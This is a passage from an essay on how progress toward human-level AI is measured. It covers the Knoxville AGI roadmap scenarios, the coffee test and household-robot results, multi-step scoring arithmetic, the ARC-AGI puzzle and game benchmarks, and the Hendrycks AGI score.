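The group also listed 14 broad areas of human competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation, reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modeling oneself and others, building and creation, and dealing with quantities. Each area has several parts. Memory, for example, includes working memory and memory for past events, and actuation includes tool use and navigation.

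Adams and colleagues nonetheless thought it "practically impossible" to develop a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of AGI, because human general intelligence is so varied. Even two people with similar overall ability can have quite different strengths. Cognitive science could not supply a complete list of competencies either, so the group called its own list an intuitive aid for inventing tasks. These problems of definition and weighting would remain even if every competence developed independently of the others. Goertzel was one of the twelve authors, but the article does not use cognitive synergy to explain these problems.

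The group also declined to put the competencies in order. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come first, with language and inference later. Researchers who built systems on logic found it more natural to start with language and inference. Any official order would have favored one camp's designs and made the other camp appear to be making no progress.

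Later developments have largely vindicated this decision. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got only 50.1 percent right, compared with 90.1 percent for people. Children learn to read a clock long before they can prove theorems, so a roadmap that followed childhood development would have placed the olympiad far after the clock and badly misled readers in 2025 about what AI could do.

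Without an order, however, there is no obvious midpoint. The group came closest to one on its map. One axis has four of the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of childhood, and the other has three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development: internalized speech, learning just beyond one's present level with help, and the use of a culture's tools. Vygotsky did not offer these as successive stages, so it is hard to say what a position on that axis means. The map also brings back some of the ordering that the group had refused to impose on competencies, since it places the milestones by the level of human development they require.

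The group offered the same rough marks of progress that Goertzel used, at 25, 50 and 90 percent of the competency areas, provided a system did well in several different settings. It acknowledged that there was no obvious way to turn them into a precise measure.

### The milestones

The milestones are "scenarios", each combining an environment with a set of tasks. Adams and colleagues count seven but give only six their own headings. The seventh is apparently Nilsson's employment test, which they place at the far corner of the map.

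| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn a wide range of games, some of them unknown to its developers, using only picture, sound and controller |
| Preschool | Show a young child's range of abilities, as a robot or a virtual figure, in areas for blocks, conversation, ball play and acting |
| School reading | Work through the grade school reading curriculum and pass the usual assessments |
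| Story and scene comprehension | Turn a story into another form, such as a film sequence, or describe a film or cartoon in words |
| High school | Keep up academically and socially in a real class, appearing as a figure on a screen |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home |
| Nilsson's employment test | Learn to do most paid jobs |

Researchers later built a family of tests similar to the first scenario. In the high school scenario, the system does not have to see or hear, because equipment turns the classroom into a symbolic description. Where the equipment isn't good enough, staff can do the job without the students' knowledge. The group allowed such substitutes so that teams could work on one part of intelligence without waiting for others to finish the rest. The substitutes could also help test how far missing parts are to blame for poor results. If a system that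 fails by itself does well once people supply its perception, its other parts were further along than its earlier score suggested.

The group recommended an overall challenge made up of a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a setting not fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. It foresaw the grab-bag problem, which it called the "big switch statement", but replied that many of the tasks involve learning, so even specialized programs would have to be able to learn a great deal. It did not want to turn the roadmap into a contest, because the organizers would have to decide which tasks come first, and it expected any such decision to put off researchers who worked in a different order.

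### Reading and stories

The school reading test starts with picture books. A system has to match the characters in the text to the figures in the drawings and tell from a single pose what each is doing. It then moves on to chapter books, where the pictures only expand on the text. The curriculum also requires children to critique what they read, so the system should be able to judge an author's purpose, notice misinformation and consider whether the book could have been better. In the story test, the system has to go from words to images and from images to words. Children can take the same test on the same material, so their results can be compared directly with the system's.

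Machines have reached human scores on the simpler part of this. According to Stanford HAI, leading systems now match or exceed people on older tests such as SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks that mostly use short passages.

Whole novels proved harder. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested language models on 67 recent works of fiction, using 1,001 pairs of claims that each matched a true claim with a very similar false one. A model earned credit only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 percent, while readers of the books found the task easy. If GPT-4o's two judgments in each pair were independent, it judged about 75 percent of the individual claims correctly, so part of its low score came from the requirement to get both right. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and its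 score is weak evidence of how current models would do.

Google reported in May 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84.8 percent on Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about 900 videos that last up to an hour. The clock result suggests that such a system may still not handle every picture in a children's book. None of these tests fully covers the original scenarios, because choosing the right answer is easier than retelling a film or criticizing a book. Current models will attempt both tasks, but examiners then have to grade an essay instead of counting correct answers.

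Some researchers in 2011 expected that a clever special-purpose program could pass tests of this kind. The first systems to reach the human baseline on SuperGLUE, in early 2021, partly fit that description. Engineers had trained them on examples made for each task, but had started from models already trained on a very large amount of general text, which gave the systems most of their command of English. The leading models of 2026 are even harder to call narrow, since people use the same models to write software, answer legal questions and operate computers.

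The skeptics were therefore right that a machine could pass a reading test without being close to human-level AI in everything else, but they misjudged what kind of machine it would be. The machine that passed was a broad system with serious gaps, neither a narrow program nor a nearly complete mind.

### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said in an interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a protocol:

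1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection to the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI or robotics.
2. It finds the doorbell or knocker, or simply knocks.
3. When someone answers, it explains why it is there and waits for an invitation to enter.
4. It finds the kitchen.
5. It locates the coffee and the equipment.
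6. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
7. It serves the coffee in another room.

The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. In the group's sample tasks, it also has to follow a gesture toward the kitchen, avoid pets, and respond properly if it has knocked on the wrong door. It should also know, or work out, that a drip pot can be used without its top but a percolator cannot.

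The group thought that most ten-year-olds could do this in the great majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens, and that the test would be extremely hard to cheat. Engineers could give a robot a database of every coffee maker on the market, but programming the movements for each machine in each kitchen would cost far too much. The group believed the only economical approach was to build a robot that could learn this and any similar chore.

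J. Storrs Hall, one of the twelve, doubted that any robot of the time could come close to passing. In *AI*, a Foresight Institute essay from around 2010, he expected robots to become usable within a decade and skillful in the decade after.

By 2026, robots could make coffee in places their makers had prepared. *The age of household robots might finally be here* (Jacobs) describes a demonstration in one Californian kitchen, where a wheeled robot called Memo filled and tamped the coffee holder of an espresso machine, locked it in place, brewed a cup and delivered it. *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Chip.pl, 2026) describes a longer trial in a shop, where six robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT greeted customers, stocked shelves and made 147 coffees. The organizers moved goods and blocked aisles to make the work harder. But the figures cover completed tasks and not attempts, so they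 don't give a success rate. Two of the six robots also failed the company's own final exam.

Other robots have worked in homes that were new to them, usually on chores other than coffee. The best documented results come from Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains general-purpose control models for robots. In its paper *π0.5* (2025), robots put away dishes, made beds and cleaned up bedroom floors in homes absent from the training data. In the company's measured comparisons, the model averaged 83 percent success on familiar kinds of task. In a separate evaluation, it averaged 94 percent at putting named objects into a drawer, including kinds of object it had not trained on. Both figures include partial credit, because they average over subtasks such as moving one object to its proper place. If a robot succeeds with each of six dishes 83 percent of the time, independently, it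 clears all six only 33 percent of the time.

The robots' performance improved steadily as the company added homes to the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. When the company left out data from other robots in other places, success at putting named objects away fell from 94 to 31 percent. These results support the Knoxville group's view that breadth of learning is the practical way to cope with an unfamiliar house. The steady improvement is also an example of partial progress that a team could measure as it happened, with no long period in which the robot could do almost nothing.

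A year later, in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), one general model made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as the separate models the company had tuned for each job, and sometimes faster. This fits poorly with tricky cognitive synergy, which implies that a specialist should win. However, the specialists were not much simpler than the general model, which had learned partly from their experience. When the general model tried an unfamiliar task, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, it completed only part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The coffee test allows questions, so a robot might legitimately get some of this help from the householder, but examiners would have to decide how much to allow before the householder is doing the planning.

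The HomeBody system takes a different approach, as described in Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech let the language model GPT-6 Astra direct a small humanoid robot in a kitchen it had not seen before. The model chooses among five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and decides where to use them. The robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled milk and, on request, found someone's medicine in a drawer. So far the team has shown two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen. In a separate test with two robot arms, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded at a harder task in only 2 of 20.

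None of these trials ran the whole protocol, from a stranger's front door to a cup in the living room. The most useful success rates for making coffee come from simulated kitchens. *CheckVLA* (2026) uses RoboCasa365, a collection of 365 household tasks in 2,500 such kitchens, and its system had the best published average in July 2026, at 36.1 percent. In September, *ZimaBlue* (2026) reported results for individual tasks, each tried 50 times. Its model averaged 78.1 percent on single-step tasks, such as closing a fridge or turning on a kettle, but succeeded at preparing coffee only 22 percent of the time, even though it had trained on that task.

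### Twelve steps

One would expect the gap between 78 and 22 percent if a robot has to do several things in a row. Suppose the full coffee test has twelve independent steps, from ringing the bell to setting down the cup, and failing any of them ends the attempt.

| Success at each step | Whole task completed | Average share of steps done before a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 31% |
| 90% | 28% | 54% |
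| 95% | 54% | 73% |
| 99% | 89% | 94% |

As with the earlier ten-step tasks, the threshold comes from the number of steps and the scoring rule, and no component helps any other. The scores in the last column, which give credit for the steps a robot completes before its first mistake, rise much more evenly.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge shows how partial credit can change a comparison. Teams' systems had to carry out long household chores in simulated homes, though the highlights of Stanford HAI's survey call these "real household tasks". The survey gives both the share of chores that each system finished and a score with partial credit. The best team finished 12.4 percent and scored about 26 percent with partial credit. Two other teams, Comet and SimpleAI Robot, finished almost the same share of chores, at 11.4 and 10.8 percent, but Comet led by 25 percent to 16 with partial credit.

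Real steps are not equally hard, however. In the *ZimaBlue* results, setting up the mug at the coffee machine was also tested as a separate task, and the model succeeded only 44 percent of the time. *RoboCasa365* (2026) reports the same weakness in a different model, which often failed to place the mug correctly under the machine. If setting up the mug is as hard within the longer task, the *ZimaBlue* model could make coffee at most 44 percent of the time, even if it did every other step perfectly. By contrast, it successfully scrubbed a cutting board, which also takes several steps, 90 percent of the time. A low score on a long task can therefore come from one bad step, and engineers need the results for each step to find it.

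Robots can also recover from mistakes. If a robot with 95 percent reliability per step notices every failure and can try again once, having broken nothing, its reliability per step rises to 99.75 percent. It then completes the twelve-step task 97 percent of the time instead of 54. The ability to notice failures is useless by itself, but here it adds 43 percentage points to the success rate for the whole task and fewer than five to the average success rate per step. A team that counted only finished cups of coffee could easily mistake this for strong synergy.

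In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to separate such abilities. They reconstructed a room in a real home as a simulation, varied it to make 50 layouts, and gave separate scores for discovering what needs doing, reasoning from context, handling objects, recovering from failure and coping with disturbances. In one disturbance, someone moves the coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it. Control models that could handle objects did poorly when they had to find out what needed doing, but they improved substantially when a language model planned and checked their work. A good planner was not enough, though, because the controller also had to follow the planner's instructions. In the real home, performance fell but the ranking of the systems stayed broadly the same. The parts depended on one another, but separate scores still let the researchers see which one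 was holding a system back.

The same question about scoring came up with language models. Researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring rule was usually responsible. In arithmetic with several digits, for example, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. When they instead scored answers by how close they came to the correct ones, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that more than 92 percent of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, had appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a near miss. By choosing a harsh enough rule, they also made gradual improvement in image-processing networks look sudden.

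Later work shows that strict scoring can't explain every sudden gain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how accurately they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, scores rose above chance only once prediction error fell below a certain level. This threshold remained when the researchers used continuous scoring rules, which give partial credit. A jump that remains under these rules may mean that several abilities have begun to work together or that the model has gained a single necessary one, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two.

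## Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles and games

Goertzel conceded that an intermediate test might resist gaming if it consisted of varied tasks that nobody announced in advance. The fullest trial of that idea is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs it. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

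The series has had three versions. AI systems did badly on each at first and then improved quickly, which resembles the long failure and sudden jump that Goertzel predicted. He expected the jump to come when a set of interacting components was complete, so testing his explanation requires knowing what caused the improvement as well as how quickly it happened.

### Efficiency instead of skill

Chollet introduced the puzzles alongside a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers can buy skill by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did for chess, or by giving a system enormous amounts of practice. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Leaving out some weights, his measure is an average over many tasks of

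difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalizing means coping with situations that the system's knowledge and practice did not cover. If two systems master equally difficult tasks, but one needs twenty times as much knowledge and practice, it gets a twentieth of the score. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. The puzzles are a practical substitute. They try to hold the bottom of the fraction roughly constant, so that testers can compare people and machines by their scores.

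To control for prior knowledge, the puzzles use only ideas that small children have, such as symmetry and the idea that objects hold together. To control for practice, each puzzle has its own rule and shows only a few examples of it.

This invented puzzle uses a rule that Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives as typical. The first example shows a grid with a red square of four cells and a single blue cell. In the matching output, only the red square remains. The rule could be to keep red things, keep squares, remove the smallest object or keep the largest. In the second example, the grid contains a green L of five cells, a red bar of two and a single blue cell, and only the green L remains. Of the four rules, only keeping the largest object fits both examples. The test grid has a red square of four cells, a blue bar of three and a yellow cross of five, so the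 solver must return a grid containing only the yellow cross, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

### The two puzzle versions

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. In the first contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Programs of this type dominated for the next three years. Language models became much larger over the same period but made little progress on the puzzles. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026.

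Scores had stalled until two methods raised them in 2024. In that year's contest, entrants reached 53.5 percent by training their models further on each puzzle's examples before answering it. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, brought large gains for general-purpose models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 percent by July 2026.

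The first version was also easier to game than its designers had hoped. Six months into the prize, ARC Prize conceded that a large fraction of the puzzles were of little use for measuring general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the colored grids but required more steps of reasoning. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve them all. People took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

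A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with a score of 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at 20 cents a puzzle. A year later, four teams passed the 85 percent mark for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen and Austria's Fields Model Initiative built the winning system. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that the system solved 91.25 percent using open-source AI without an internet connection. Anthropic's general-purpose model Opus 5 had already scored 90.4 percent.

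### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

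This is a simplified version of the Knoxville workshop's first scenario, in which a system would learn arbitrary video games from picture, sound and controller. The ARC games have no sound and don't require quick reactions, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognizable objects. Commercial games are harder to interpret as tests of learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, but it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Players have published complete guides to FireRed since its release in 2004, so a model may have been trained on detailed descriptions of the game.

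In practice, the foundation considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game took a 200-line program, they were too alike if a single 200-line program could solve both. The foundation also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the easy opening level. Of the 135 games it kept, 110 are private. It made these harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

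Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person might not solve them all.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions a fairly good human needed by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Beating the human earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

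Suppose an AI completes three of five levels, matching the human on the first and taking twice as many actions on the next two. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15 percent. Simply counting completed levels would give 60 percent. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Ignoring thinking time is reasonable because Chollet's definition concerns knowledge and experience, but it means that a perfect score can be very expensive.

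### From near zero to a perfect score

When the foundation released the games, no leading model reached 1 percent. Its paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 the best score, 0.5 percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports the figures first published, in which Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent. Those figures measured models against the second-best of ten human players, a harder standard than the one in the revised paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that its successor reached 7.8 percent about three months later, and that the games would be solved by the end of the year if the trend continued.

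High scores did not come until September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Earlier reasoning kept |
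|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at release | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Astra's standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $20 a game. People were much cheaper, even where the model needed fewer moves.

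### What produced the jumps

Squaring makes steady improvement look sudden. A model that finished every level but took eight times as many actions as a person would score 1.6 percent. Halving its actions three times would raise that to 6, then 25, then 100 percent. But squaring can't explain the scores at release. The testers stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the median human, so any level it completes earns at least about 4 percent of the available credit. Opus 4.6's total of 0.5 percent therefore means that it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, so its low score came mostly from levels it did not complete. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs that traced the scores of two slightly later models to recurring faults in reasoning.

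A missing component explains part of the rise. The standard set-up kept a model's written replies between turns but discarded its private reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two general settings that kept this reasoning and summarized older material when it grew too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3 percent, compared with 7.8 percent under the standard set-up. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

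This resembles the impaired system that Goertzel and Wigmore imagined, though memory may simply be necessary for these games, without any synergy. We can roughly apply the check from Goertzel's 2026 plan by treating retained reasoning as one mechanism and the improvement from Sol to Astra as another. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6 percent with its reasoning kept. The combined gain is therefore only about 5 points more than the sum of the separate gains (98.6 − 38.3 − 62.7 + 7.8). This estimate is crude because OpenAI spoke of tripling its score, whereas 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two figures may come from different games or settings. The 100 percent limit on scores could also hide some synergy.

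More computation at test time made a large difference in some conditions. General-purpose models could make progress on ARC-AGI-1 only by reasoning before answering. ARC Prize (2025) credits the next year's gains to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly revises its own attempt. On the games, Astra's standard score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 at maximum. The total cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because Astra planned better and made fewer moves. When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.4 percent at medium effort and 98.6 at maximum. Extra thinking seems to have partly made up for poor memory, since it barely raised the score when Astra could remember its reasoning.

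The effect of practice on similar puzzles is harder to measure, because companies rarely disclose their training data. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether on purpose or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's number code for colors (3 for green and 6 for magenta) while solving a puzzle, though its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test.

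Practice may also have helped with the games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the gain. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and a rival model, Kimi K3. It improved over Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

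None of these causes excludes the others. A model that has practiced on thousands of invented games may have become better at learning games, but Chollet's formula would still give it a lower score because of the practice. The practice hardly matters to a company selling a useful product, but it matters a great deal if the score is supposed to predict how the model will do on something nobody thought to train it for.

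### Objections about format and help

A language model has to work through data for 4,096 cells to take in a picture that a person sees at a glance, so perhaps the early models understood the games well enough but could not read the picture properly. The foundation replies with an experiment by researchers at Duke University, who used three of the public games to build a harness, which is software around a model that manages its memory and tools. The harness let the model write code to search its own history. In a variant of a game they had not built it for, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent with the harness, although the model received the picture in the same way as before. In another game it scored 0 with or without the harness.

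This shows that the format did not prevent success in the first game, but not whether the model could see the second one properly. The foundation also concludes that harnesses built by hand do not carry over reliably to new games, so a high score with one may reflect the engineers' intelligence. It therefore kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard. For the same reason, it disregards all scores on the public games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100 percent on those games by replaying human moves.

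OpenAI's complaint was different, since its two settings were features of the product that any customer could use. Chollet accepted the distinction, ruling out software made for the benchmark but allowing general settings available to all users, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. They still differ enough that GPT-6.2 Astra is either at human level on these games or about 30 points short, depending on whether its memory counts as part of the model.

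The secrecy that protects the private games also makes outside research harder. The foundation does not release them for general academic use, so *Schema* (2026) tested its agent on all 25 public games, even though the foundation tells people to ignore scores on those games. The agent, also called Schema, writes programs to model unknown environments.

### Special-purpose programs fall behind

Tricky cognitive synergy implies that a simple specialized program will beat a partly built AGI on any test. For years the ARC results fit this prediction well, and a hand-made search program led the first contest. Small systems can still do surprisingly well on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch in about four hours on one processor. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 17 percent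 on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program with no neural network solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

Search also did best on the games at first. In a preview contest in summer 2025, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture won with a score of 12.58 percent. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both were clever forms of search that relied on coming across a winning sequence, and the rules allowed them to try many actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. In the final version, the much lower limit on actions and the squared penalty made this kind of search nearly worthless.

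By December 2026, general-purpose models had scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the winner of its contest. Tufa Labs won the contest, which drew 4,923 teams, with 72.56 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent in the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with its reasoning kept. If these models are part-built AGIs, this comes close to the single counterexample that would refute tricky cognitive synergy, since thousands of people had tried to build something better for a grand prize of $700,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the winning entries had to run offline and the contest used a separate set of private games. But the best entries were hardly simple programs, and the much simpler ones scored far lower.

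### Whether success carried over

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose rapidly within six months. But rapid gains on the earlier versions had not transferred well to the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 percent on both earlier sets of puzzles and 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Part of the drop is due to its poor memory in the standard set-up, but it still scored below 40 percent when its reasoning was kept.

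This fits badly with a single critical level of completeness, after which ability should jump on many kinds of task at about the same time. The three versions of ARC have a good deal in common, yet scores on them jumped at different dates. One could argue that only the last jump marked the critical level. Games and research mathematics are different kinds of task, and in its December results ARC Prize linked success on the games to recent mathematical work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It argued that both draw on setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. But physical skill did not keep pace. In the month Astra reached 99.9 percent, the robot model in the *ZimaBlue* paper made coffee in simulated kitchens 22 percent of the time.

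ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for general-purpose models for about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. This may be because more of what a model learns from one version now helps with the next, or because companies have become faster at preparing for a new format. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so a test like Witness, which developers have had no chance to study, is more informative.

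The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. It describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and says this gap is a moving target by definition. Each version can therefore show that AI still lacks something, but a score is not the percentage of the way AI has come to human-level AGI. As of July 2026, Opus 5's scores were 97.5 percent on the first version, 90.4 percent on the second and 30.2 percent on the third.

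## A percentage score for AGI and the dispute over averaging

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposed an "AGI score" that, unlike an ARC score, is meant to show how far AI has come toward AGI. On a scale where 100 percent is AGI, it gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 58 percent. The 33 researchers who wrote it included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Kevin McGrew and Gary Marcus, who later disputed the commentary in Nature.

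"A Definition of AGI" describes AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a "well-educated adult". A score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, so many university graduates would presumably score lower. The definition covers only mental abilities, so a robot's ability to make coffee or a system's profitability doesn't add to the score.

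### Ten domains, ten points each

The scheme rests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its evidence comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a smaller number of abilities that would account for the correlations among many tests. If people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, but less reliably on puzzles with shapes, the vocabulary tests probably draw on a distinct ability. Over a century of such work has produced a three-level hierarchy, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and g, the general factor, at the top. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this hierarchy, explicitly or implicitly.

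Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and gave each of them ten points.

| Domain | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems ranging from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
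| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
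| Speed | React to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 58 |

The framework lists task descriptions rather than fixed questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This offers some protection against gaming, and the group also advises graders to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. The drawback is that graders have to use judgment.

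They also award points in rather large steps. Retrieval, for example, has six points for fluency and four for not making things up, and GPT-5 got none of the four. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it gave invented answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. Another company's model from the same period might therefore have picked up some of those points. (Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors of the framework.)

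Vision and hearing account for 10 points of GPT-5's 31-point lead over GPT-4, which could not attempt either because the version the group graded could not process images or sound. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13 points. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage.

Elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-5's total is 57 percent. The discrepancy comes from working memory, which gets 5 points in the summary table but only 4 in the detailed results: two for text, one for images and one for connecting different senses. Two careful graders could easily differ by more than one point.

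In August, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so any official scores for 2026 models were not posted there.

Current models would almost certainly score higher. For instance, the framework counts puzzles like those in ARC-AGI toward on-the-spot reasoning, and the best models now solve more than 90 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI's first two versions.

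Khoja forecast an even chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident of this, but he gave no scores for them. Even with full marks on everything else, a model needs at least half the points for long-term memory storage to reach 95 percent. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought memory storage needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

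### Strengths that hide weaknesses

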